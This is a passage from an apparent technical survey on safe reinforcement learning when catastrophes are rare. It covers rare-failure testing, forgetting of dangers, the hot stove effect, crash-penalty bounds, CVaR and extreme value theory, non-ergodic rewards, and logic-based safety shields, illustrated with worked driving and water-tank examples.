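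Guided testing works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of weaker agents. If the network gives a dangerous situation a low score, the tester seldom tries it and will often underestimate the risk. Replaying the exact situations that caused failures in training is simpler, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those situations while still failing in others.

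Later methods also change what happens during a run. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) added an adversary that influences the environment at every step. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, the method's estimate settled after 552 runs, while random testing took 19,306.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) have since found such failures in a commercial system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, they tested a self-driving truck's planning software in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a collision probability of up to 0.15%.

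Warner and colleagues then trained two programs to choose the measurement errors, using 1,000 simulated runs for each. The first, a reinforcement learning agent, caused a collision in 94.6% of its 300 test runs, but mostly by repeating one pattern of errors. The second caused nine collisions in 300 runs, with more varied and much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision; the other five were failures of the planner. These collision rates show how well the programs find collisions, not how often the truck would crash on the road, and the simulated errors were deliberately set at the upper limit of what a sensor meeting its specification would produce.

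Language model developers have a similar problem, since a model can behave well in a small test and still give a dangerous answer among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and extrapolate from the highest values. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input, so testers can sample those more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Because examples of a rare event are scarce, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) guides the search with a substitute score that varies even among samples without the event.

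Training on rare failures can also make an agent safer, but as a robot's policy improves, random data collection provides fewer failures to learn from. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the curse of rarity. The researchers train a model to predict which situations will cause a failure and collect more data there. Together with a switch between two policies, this reduced failure rates by 59 to 67% in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8 to 25% on benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

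The robots switch policies because learning the rare cases can harm ordinary performance. In a small classification test by He and colleagues, training on data that covered ten rare regions instead of only one raised accuracy on the other nine from 45% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%. Their robots therefore use the original policy in ordinary situations and the specially trained one when the predicted risk is high.

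Reinforcement learning may also fail to repair a gap in earlier training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a medical model trained on too few examples of emergencies. It scored +0.337 overall but −0.285 on high-risk cases. When trained on no high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning could not reward that choice. When 30% of the high-risk examples were kept, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled runs. Further reinforcement learning reduced the worst outcomes, but the model still rarely followed the best procedure.

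### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

An agent can also learn about a danger and then forget it. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. The player stands on a slope and can step left or right, but sometimes slips at random. The reward grows with height, but a player who goes too far to the right falls off the top and the run ends. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and step back whenever the player goes beyond it.

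The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action. It quickly learned a nearly optimal policy. As training continued, it switched between that policy and one that always moved right, and it kept falling off at a constant rate.

Lipton and colleagues attribute this to how a neural network stores what it has learned. A table has a separate entry for each state, so the entry for the cliff edge stays the same while the agent is elsewhere. In a network, all states share the same weights. Once the agent avoids the edge, new data contain almost no falls, and updates for other states can also change the estimate for the edge. Eventually the network may rate a step to the right too highly, and the agent falls again. Keeping old experience helps only for a while, because falls make up less and less of it.

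Their remedy is a second network that learns to predict whether a crash will follow within a few steps. Half of its training examples come from the moments before past crashes, however rare crashes have become. The method then lowers the agent's reward estimate in proportion to the predicted danger. In the slope game, agents with this penalty entirely stopped falling within 14 runs. They also did far better than the ordinary network at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

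The results on the Atari game *Seaquest* were less clear. The agents with the penalty scored more points but lost lives about as often as the ordinary agents. They lost fewer lives early in training and later accepted more losses in exchange for points. An agent that remembers a danger will still take the risk if the reward makes it worthwhile. Some crashes also have to happen before the method can prevent others, which is acceptable in a game but not on a road.

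*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps for each. Two of the three algorithms showed signs of forgetting earlier tasks after a switch. The third, which learns from a store of past experience, kept its skill at an old task while the store held enough samples of that task, and lost it as new data replaced them. In this study the experimenters took the old situations away, whereas in the slope game the agent stopped encountering them because it had learned to stay away.

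The same loss can affect a component meant to warn of danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a four-legged robot together with a network that predicts falls and corrects risky actions. As the robot improves, falls become rare and the predictor may forget what leads to them. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each, much as Lipton and colleagues did.

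Language models can similarly lose safe behaviour they learned in training when developers later fine-tune them on other data. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a training method to make that behaviour more durable.

### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also make an agent too cautious. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never finds out that the experience was unusual. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) attributes the effect to the fact that a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates it stops choosing it, so the mistake remains.

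On the small driving map, suppose an agent tries each road once and from then on always takes the one with the higher average return so far. The detour always returns 14. In 27% of cases, the first drive on the direct road crashes, for a return of about −11, and the agent never takes that road again. If the first drive succeeds but the second crashes, the road's average falls to about 10.5 and the agent abandons it then. Within two drives, 47% of such agents abandon the direct road, although its expected return is higher than the detour's.

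Denrell shows that the bias remains even if the learner only samples less after poor results, rather than stopping. In his example, payoffs vary symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of 1 shrinks to about 0.17 as the ten new results dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over many learners, the final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

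Better statistical methods remove only part of the bias. A Bayesian learner, which weighs each result correctly against prior knowledge, has no bias on average across all options. But Denrell proves that most such learners still underestimate an option with normally distributed payoffs if they sample it more after good results. The effect disappears as the number of samples grows.

Most agents underestimate the risk of a rare crash at first because they haven't seen one. If a road has a crash probability of 0.001, about 90% of agents see no crash in their first 100 drives. The other 10% see at least one and estimate the risk at 1% or more, at least ten times too high. These agents may avoid the road from then on and never correct their estimate. The rest keep driving there and underestimate the risk until they crash.

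The hot stove effect can therefore reduce crashes, but it is a poor substitute for a cautious objective. It makes agents with the same reward behave differently depending on their early luck, and they avoid good roads as well as bad ones. Exploration weakens the effect by sending the agent back to roads it has rejected, which also causes more crashes. Forgetting may weaken it too. In a table, a low estimate stays fixed once the agent stops visiting a state, but in a neural network it can drift upwards until the agent tries that state again.

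### When a rare danger becomes common

An event can be rare in training simply because the conditions that cause it are rare there. Suppose a car crashes on 5% of drives on ice and never otherwise, and 1% of training drives are on ice. The overall crash probability is then 0.05%, and a training record of 1,000 drives has a 61% chance of containing no crash. If the same policy is then used in a place where 40% of drives are on ice, it still crashes on 5% of drives on ice, but it now crashes on 2% of all drives, forty times as often as in training.

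Löhr and colleagues simulate a change of this kind in a hospital, where a program decides whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Among patients with unusual symptoms, the training data contain about 330 who are healthy and only 6 with sepsis, or less than 2%. Among patients with unusual symptoms who arrive later, 27% have sepsis. The program loses 20 points for sending a patient with sepsis home, against at most 2 for correct treatment.

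A program that minimised average loss still averaged a loss of 10.2 in its worst cases. A credal method reduced this to 6.7 but raised the average loss over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. The credal method works because its range of plausible diagnoses widens when few training patients resemble the new one. Applying the same cautious decision rule to a single estimate also reduced the worst losses, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the average loss. A method that trains on the worst losses in the data avoided the catastrophic decisions when the data included a few of the unusual sepsis cases, but failed when it included none.

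An agent could instead keep learning after conditions change, but then it may forget how to act safely under the old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots. In one task, a running robot has to stay below 3.2 metres per second while the experimenters remove or restore one of its legs every million time steps. Across the paper's three benchmarks, existing methods generally failed to both respect the safety limits and retain earlier skills. Two new algorithms, which discourage changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier conditions, only partly solved the problem. The experimenters also told the agents when each change occurred, whereas a car on a freezing road would first have to detect the ice.

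## Can a larger penalty or a risk-averse objective stop it?

A designer can try to reduce the crash risk an agent accepts by raising the crash penalty, or by replacing the average return with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. In tasks with no randomness, a large enough penalty stops an optimal agent from crashing. When crashes happen by chance, both changes usually lower the implied risk tolerance without bringing it to zero.

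### Where a finite penalty is enough

On the large driving map, the break-even penalty for one shortcut was about 80. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. In that paper, a state is viable if some policy can avoid a crash from there forever. A car heading for a cliff is no longer in a viable state once it can't brake in time.

According to their theorem, if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy that starts in a viable state avoids the crash and earns as much reward as any crash-free policy can. Setting the penalty far above this threshold does no harm in theory, because the optimal agent never incurs it.

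The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Every action has one certain result.
- Rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less because of discounting.
- Once a crash has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed maximum time.
- The agent finds the exact optimum.

The time limit matters because an agent can keep collecting reward between losing control and crashing, while discounting shrinks the penalty for the later crash. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit while falling off the near edge. Suppose crossing the shelf takes 5 units and discounting divides rewards and penalties by 2.7 for each unit of delay. By their formula, the robot stays on the shelf if the penalty for hitting the ground exceeds 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit, 295 for a fall of 5 units and about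 43,900 for a fall of 10. They therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is leaving the shelf.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example from the paper, a satellite has to settle into a stable orbit. If it earns reward only for reaching that orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 point per step for being near the right height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because satellites moving too fast to recover also earn that reward.

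Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound under similar assumptions:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the crash. C is the amount the agent loses at every step after a crash, forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ).

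With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an H of 10, a car that has passed the point of no return can collect at most 1 point per step for ten steps, a discounted total of 9.56. A car that stays safe collects at least 0. Under the bound, C must exceed 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. Discounted over ten steps, that penalty is worth 9.56, which cancels the maximum gain. The required single penalty rises to about 173 if H is 100, and to about 15,100 if H is 500.

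Thomas and colleagues built this bound into an algorithm that learns a model of the task, looks ten steps ahead and recalculates C from the rewards it has seen. In several simulated robot tasks, it had fewer safety violations than competing methods while earning comparable rewards. With a learned model, the guarantee holds only if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The algorithm instead averages over several models, because planning for the worst prediction hampered exploration.

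### What chance does to the guarantee

In a deterministic task, an agent that chooses a fatal action is certain to receive the full penalty. When a crash has probability q, the penalty lowers the expected return by only q times its size, so the penalty needed to outweigh a fixed gain grows roughly as 1/q. That is why lowering the tolerance on the large map from 1% to 0.1% took about ten times the penalty. With any finite penalty, the agent will still prefer a shortcut if its crash risk is low enough.

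A single fixed task is more manageable, because it offers a limited number of deterministic policies and their crash probabilities can't be arbitrarily close together without being equal. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, use this to calculate what they call the Minmax penalty:

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / κ

R_max and R_min are again the highest and lowest rewards per step. D is the longest average time any policy can take to end the run. κ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If two policies differ in crash probability by only 0.001, the penalty has to be a thousand times as large as in a task where one always crashes and the other never does.

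Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty above this value, the optimal policy has the lowest crash probability the task allows, whatever the other rewards are. They define a policy as safe if no other policy crashes less often, so a policy that crashes in 20% of runs can still count as safe.

The formula is hard to use directly. Two equally safe detours make κ zero, so the formula gives no finite penalty, and in practice one would have to ignore such ties. The formula can also give a far larger penalty than necessary, because it has to cover every possible reward within the range. Suppose the slowest route on the large map took 1,000 steps and κ were 0.001. With rewards spanning about 300 points, the Minmax penalty would be about 300 million.

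The paper also claims that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. That cannot be true in general, because if the safest route is also the quickest, the agent takes it without any penalty. In the paper's four-state example, a smaller penalty was sometimes enough to produce a safe policy.

The accompanying algorithm does not calculate D and κ. It records the highest and lowest returns the agent has estimated for any state, and uses the difference between them as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. Leaving out κ amounts to setting it to 1, its value in a deterministic task. If accidents still happen, they lower the return estimates, which raises the penalty. The procedure does not guarantee that the penalty reaches the value the theorem requires.

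Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the learned penalty on a small grid with a lava cell, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, the agent often fell into the lava when the penalty was small and learned slowly when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made random moves more common, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still fell in more often because it started right beside the lava.

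In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. A standard learning algorithm and two methods with a separate limit on crashes earned high rewards but kept colliding. With the learned penalty added, the standard algorithm collided far less often but earned somewhat lower rewards. The learned penalty treats all crashes as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a child.

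### When no policy is safe

If every policy carries some risk, no penalty, even an infinite one, can bring that risk to zero. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a worst-case limit, proves that an unbounded penalty eliminates violations if the best policy has a finite value. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy has a value of minus infinity, and an agent would have no reason to prefer a crash probability of 0.1% to one of 50%.

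A very large finite penalty does rank such policies, but it makes the agent give up almost any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in risk. With a penalty of 45 million on the large map, the agent would drive 45 extra steps to lower its crash probability by one in a million. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if some policy can withstand all of them. If no policy can, they expect penalties to lead to worse policies than an explicit limit on risk would.

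A penalty is also a poor way to aim for a particular non-zero risk. Suppose a designer accepts crashes in 5% of drives on the large map. The car could meet this target by taking the shortcut on a random 37% of drives. But the agent always takes the shortcut when the penalty is below the break-even point and never takes it when the penalty is above. At the break-even point, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected return, so the 37% mixture has no advantage over the others. Massiani and colleagues prove the same for a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to such targets, which constrained optimisation addresses.

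### How large penalties upset learning

The theorems describe agents that have already found the optimum, but a large penalty can make it much harder to find, even for an agent that still drives and explores.

Suppose a shortcut crashes once in 1,000 drives and the penalty is 44,700 points. The penalty averages 44.7 points per drive, about as much as the shortcut saves, but the agent experiences it as hundreds of drives without a loss and then one loss of 44,700. If the agent corrects its estimate of the shortcut's value by a tenth of the error after each drive, a crash lowers the estimate by about 4,500 points, and the drop takes 44 safe drives to shrink to 45 points. Until then, the agent's ranking of the routes depends on how recently it crashed.

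Averaging over more drives reduces the noise, but with the larger penalty it takes about 20,000 drives to bring the typical error down to 10 points. With the original penalty of 40, the return of a single drive has a typical error of about 9 points. Large penalties also lengthened training in the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

The proof of Massiani and colleagues relies on the penalty leaving the values of safe states unchanged. But a neural network shares its weights across states, so a huge loss in one state can distort the value estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with neural networks. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although it is usually impossible to calculate.

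A bonus for exploration can also outweigh the penalty. Some algorithms reward the agent for acting unpredictably, and a setting called the temperature controls the size of this bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a high enough temperature eventually overcomes any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. But the bonus can also encourage an agent to stay away from danger, because it can vary its actions more freely there. In a simulated pendulum task, agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum further from the failure region. When the researchers used only each agent's most likely action, the resulting policy withstood more noise.

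### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Löhr and colleagues' tail agent maximised conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With an α of 0.05, an agent judges a route by its worst 50 drives in every 1,000. With an α of 1, CVaR is the ordinary average return.

Let W, L and S again be the returns of a successful risky drive, a crash and the safe route. If the crash probability q is below α, the worst fraction α contains all the crashes and some successful drives. The average over that fraction is:

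CVaR = (q × L + (α − q) × W) / α = W − (q / α) × (W − L)

Setting this equal to S gives q = α × (W − S) / (W − L). The fraction (W − S) / (W − L) is the original implied risk tolerance t, so the new tolerance is α times t. If q is above α, the worst fraction α of outcomes are all crashes, and the agent rejects the route whenever S is higher than L.

On the large map, an α of 0.05 lowers the tolerance from 0.153 to about 0.0077, or 0.77%. The agent now refuses the shortcut with its 13.5% crash risk, but it would still accept one where it crashes once in 1,000 drives. The worst 50 of 1,000 drives on that safer shortcut would be one crash at −85 and 49 arrivals at 209, which average 203, well above the detour's 164.

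| α | Implied risk tolerance | Crash penalty with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 334 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 2,690 |
| 0.05 | 0.77% | 5,630 |
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 29,100 |
| 0.0065 | 0.1% | 44,700 |

In a choice between these two routes, CVaR has the same effect as a larger penalty, but the designer doesn't have to change α when someone rescales the rewards. The tolerance still depends on t, so a designer who doesn't know how much risk the reward makes worth taking can't tell how much the agent will still accept under CVaR.

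CVaR also gives more weight to bad outcomes that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose traffic delays the detour by 60 steps on 5% of drives. With an α of 0.05, CVaR counts only those drives, so the detour's value falls from 164 to 104. The agent's tolerance for crash risk on the shortcut then rises from 0.77% to 1.8%, and it may therefore risk a crash to avoid traffic.

### Faster driving with fewer rollovers

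*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used CVaR to train a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground, rewarding it for speed towards the next checkpoint. Several neural networks, called critics, each predict a range of possible returns for an action. The agent pools these predictions and maximises the average of the worst tenth. The paper labels this setting 0.9 because its α is the share of returns left out of the average.

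Pooling makes the agent cautious when the critics disagree. Suppose one of five critics predicts a 50% chance of a rollover and the other four predict none, so the pooled chance is 10%. The average return falls by only a tenth of the difference between the returns for success and a rollover, but the average of the worst tenth of returns falls to the return for a rollover. The method may miss a danger that no critic has learned to predict, much as the tail agent of Löhr and colleagues drove through hazard cells that had no recorded crashes.

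RACER also limits the car's speed at first. It raises the limit as long as doing so improves the predicted worst outcomes.

| Test | Failures in training, standard method | Failures, RACER | Final speed, standard method | Final speed, RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 4 | 2 | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |
| Simulation, flat ground | 287 | 69 | 5.87 m/s | 6.81 m/s |
| Simulation, bumpy ground | 363 | 100 | 4.23 m/s | 4.59 m/s |

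On the real car, the standard method had two failures above 2 metres per second and RACER had none, but these counts are too small to prove much. The simulated results are stronger because they average five training runs of 250,000 steps each. Removing the gradual speed limit raised failures on flat ground from 69 to 108, and removing the special handling of uncertainty raised them to 122, still far below 287.

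Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a cautious agent ends up driving faster because rare, extreme losses disrupt a network's training, so an agent that crashes less learns more accurate estimates. But performance fell sharply when the agent considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less (α ≤ 0.05). This limits the method, because a designer who wants a very low crash tolerance needs a small α.

CVaR is also awkward to optimise one step at a time, because the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. RACER applies CVaR separately in each state, without accounting for that earlier reward.

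Stachowicz and Levine aimed to reduce failures enough to train a fast policy, and they do not present RACER as a safety guarantee. They expect that eliminating failures would require more knowledge of the task. The credal agent that Löhr and colleagues published in 2026 avoided every crash, but it had a completely safe detour and records of every cell.

### Extrapolating from milder losses

A small α leaves very little data to average. In an experiment in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024), the agent minimised the average loss in the worst 0.2% of runs, which is only four runs in a batch of 2,000.

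Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to use more of the data. For many kinds of random loss, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution. It has two parameters: a scale σ and a shape ξ, which is larger when extreme losses are more common. The method fits the curve to all losses above a threshold u and estimates the average of the worst ones from it:

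average worst loss ≈ u + σ / (1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ)

Here s is the share of runs above the threshold divided by α, and ξ must be below 1 and not zero. Suppose 10% of the 2,000 runs lose more than 100 points, and the fitted curve has σ = 20 and ξ = 0.4. With an α of 0.002, s is 50 and the estimate is about 450 points, based on 200 losses instead of four.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier built this curve into the critic of a CVaR agent. In one test, a simulated running robot had a 5% chance of losing 50 points at each step on which it exceeded a speed limit. The new agent exceeded the limit on 2.9% of steps, compared with 17 to 41% for three other risk-averse agents, and earned almost as much reward as the best of them. In a walking task, 3.0% of its steps were risky, compared with 15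 to 20% for the others, but it earned the least reward of the four. A penalty on one risky step in 20 is also much more common than most catastrophes.

Davar and colleagues applied their later method to hedging, in which a bank that has sold a stock option buys other assets to limit its losses. The agent had to choose how much of one type of risk to offset. With the same number of simulated price paths, it came closer to the best choice than an agent that averaged the worst losses, and the advantage was greater with 1,000 paths than with 10,000. Neither agent found the exact best choice. The method estimates the effect of each parameter separately, so it suits policies with few parameters, not large neural networks.

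Hedging losses range continuously from small to ruinous, so moderate losses contain information about extreme ones. Successful drives often contain no such information about crashes. On the large map, all successful drives on the shortcut have exactly the same return, so a curve fitted to those returns could not predict the crash, however many drives were included. Extrapolation could help if the data also measured near misses, for example by recording the distance to the nearest car, and if near misses became crashes in a regular way.

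### When the average agent is ruined

Even a small crash risk adds up over repeated drives. An agent that accepts a 0.77% risk on every drive has a 54% chance of crashing at least once in 100 drives. Critics of expected return argue that an average over many agents can hide what happens to each agent over time.

A coin game shows the problem simply. A player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%, so the average gain is 5% per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. Over many tosses, a tiny fraction of players become rich enough to keep the average rising, while almost everyone else loses nearly everything.

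The coin game is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many agents at one time differs from the average for one agent over a long time. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a standard learning algorithm to choose what share of its wealth to stake, then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. The median run ended with 0.00025 points, while the mean was 115.

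They also trained the same algorithm on changes in the logarithm of wealth. On this scale, halving and doubling cancel out, as they do in the player's actual wealth. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. The Kelly criterion gives 25% as the best constant stake for long-term growth. Always staking that share would typically leave a player with about 50,000, so the trained agent improved greatly but did not find the optimum.

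The standard agent's policy was consistent with its objective of maximizing the mean return. When Baumann and colleagues ran the policy a million times, the mean was about 48,000, higher than the 15,883 from the 100 runs of the cautious policy. A few runs with extremely high returns accounted for the higher mean.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to agents that can be destroyed. In its example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and almost no chance of surviving 1,000.

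This example needs a less drastic remedy than the coin game. The average per trip leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make. If the return covers the robot's whole working life, the safe route has the higher expected return for any life of 23 trips or more. In the coin game, however, staking everything still gives the highest expected final wealth.

The same change would make the car on the large map far more cautious. If a crash also prevented 1,000 later drives worth 164 points each, the car's tolerance would fall from 15.3% to about 0.027% with the same crash penalty. Discounting weakens this effect.

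The average over many agents can also be the right measure. If a company has 10,000 delivery robots that fail independently, its earnings per robot will be close to the average each time the fleet makes a trip. If it can replace a robot for less than the equivalent of about 910 points, the direct route earns more even in the long run. This reasoning doesn't apply to a passenger or the owner of a single irreplaceable robot, because neither can average the losses over a fleet.

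The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues describes three remedies for non-ergodic rewards. The first learns a transformation of the return from data, instead of using the logarithm that suits the coin game, and trains the agent on changes in the transformed return. The second adds the long-term growth rate of a single run to the usual objective, with a weight the designer chooses. It calculates this rate from a geometric mean over recent steps, which multiplies results instead of adding them. The third leaves the rewards unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training run, so it experiences how gains and losses compound.

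All three can lower the probability of loss at which the agent switches to the safe option. Suppose a gamble multiplies wealth by 1.5 on a win and 0.6 on a loss, and the safe option leaves it unchanged. An agent that maximises expected wealth gambles when the probability of loss is below 56%. An agent that maximises long-term growth gambles only when it is below 44%. If a loss left only 1% of the agent's wealth, these limits would fall to 34% and 8%.

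If the loss left nothing, the growth-maximising agent would reject any option that risked it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This has the same effect as an infinite penalty, and it fails in the same way when every option carries some risk of ruin.

Researchers have tried the three methods only in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. The learned transformation needs a record of returns from complete runs, and the growth-rate method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Training on repeated choices requires the agent to learn how its situation changes over time, which is difficult in complex environments.

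## How does a shield that allows no crash work?

Even with larger penalties or risk-averse objectives, an agent usually still accepts some crash risk. Within a model of the task, a shield can remove that risk entirely by blocking every action that might make a crash unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues build such a shield from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

### Why the next step is not enough

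Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5 without hitting anything. But from there it reaches the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes. The car can avoid the collision only by braking at position 3, so the shield allows no other action there.

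A car's stopping distance grows quickly with its speed. Suppose a car can slow down by one cell per step each time it brakes. At 10 cells per step, it travels 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 more cells before it stops. At 20 cells per step, it travels 190. A shield that checked only the next step would let the slower car keep its speed until it was about 10 cells from a wall, which is far too close to stop.

### Building the shield step by step

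Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, a controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so an agent has to learn which levels keep it low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

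**The rule.** The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds. The method covers safety rules, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows." "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because a late car may still arrive.

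The shield also needs a model of what the tank can do. The model can be crude, but it has to include everything that could happen in the real tank. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the model for a delivery drone can likewise leave out the temperature and the destination, which makes it much smaller.

The rule and the model together define a game between the agent and an opponent that represents the environment. The agent sets the tank's valve, and the opponent picks any change in the water level that the model allows. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The game has 602 states, which record the water level and how long the valve has held its setting.

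An algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of states that break the rule, then adds every state where the opponent can answer any action by the agent with a move into the set. It repeats this until no more states can be added. The states left outside the set form the **winning region**, from which the agent can obey the rule forever. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

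Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The inflow could add 2 litres with no outflow, which would fill the tank. The state is already lost, although the controller has not yet broken any rule. Working backwards from there gives a limit for each second of the waiting time:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 litres |
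| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 | 93 litres |

The last row matches the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed, which forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed.

**The allowed actions.** With W for the winning region, the shield's list for a state s is:

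allowed(s) = {a : every possible next state after action a is in W}

With 94 litres in the tank and the valve closed, the shield only lets the agent keep it closed. With 50 litres and a valve that has held its setting for three seconds, the agent can choose either setting.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this list is never empty in the winning region, so the agent always has a move. They also prove that the shield blocks as little as the model permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation however the agent behaved afterwards. A cruder model therefore produces a more restrictive shield, because the shield has to allow for more possible environments.

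The finished shield is usually a large lookup table that is hard for people to interpret. Rieder and colleagues summarise such tables with decision trees that are several orders of magnitude smaller. An operator who asks why the car at position 3 can't keep its speed would learn from the tree that the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield placed before the agent requires a learning algorithm that can choose from a list of allowed actions, and several common algorithms have versions that can. A shield placed after the agent, which replaces unsafe choices, works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The replacement could be a fixed action, such as braking, or the safe action the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield picks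 the first safe one.

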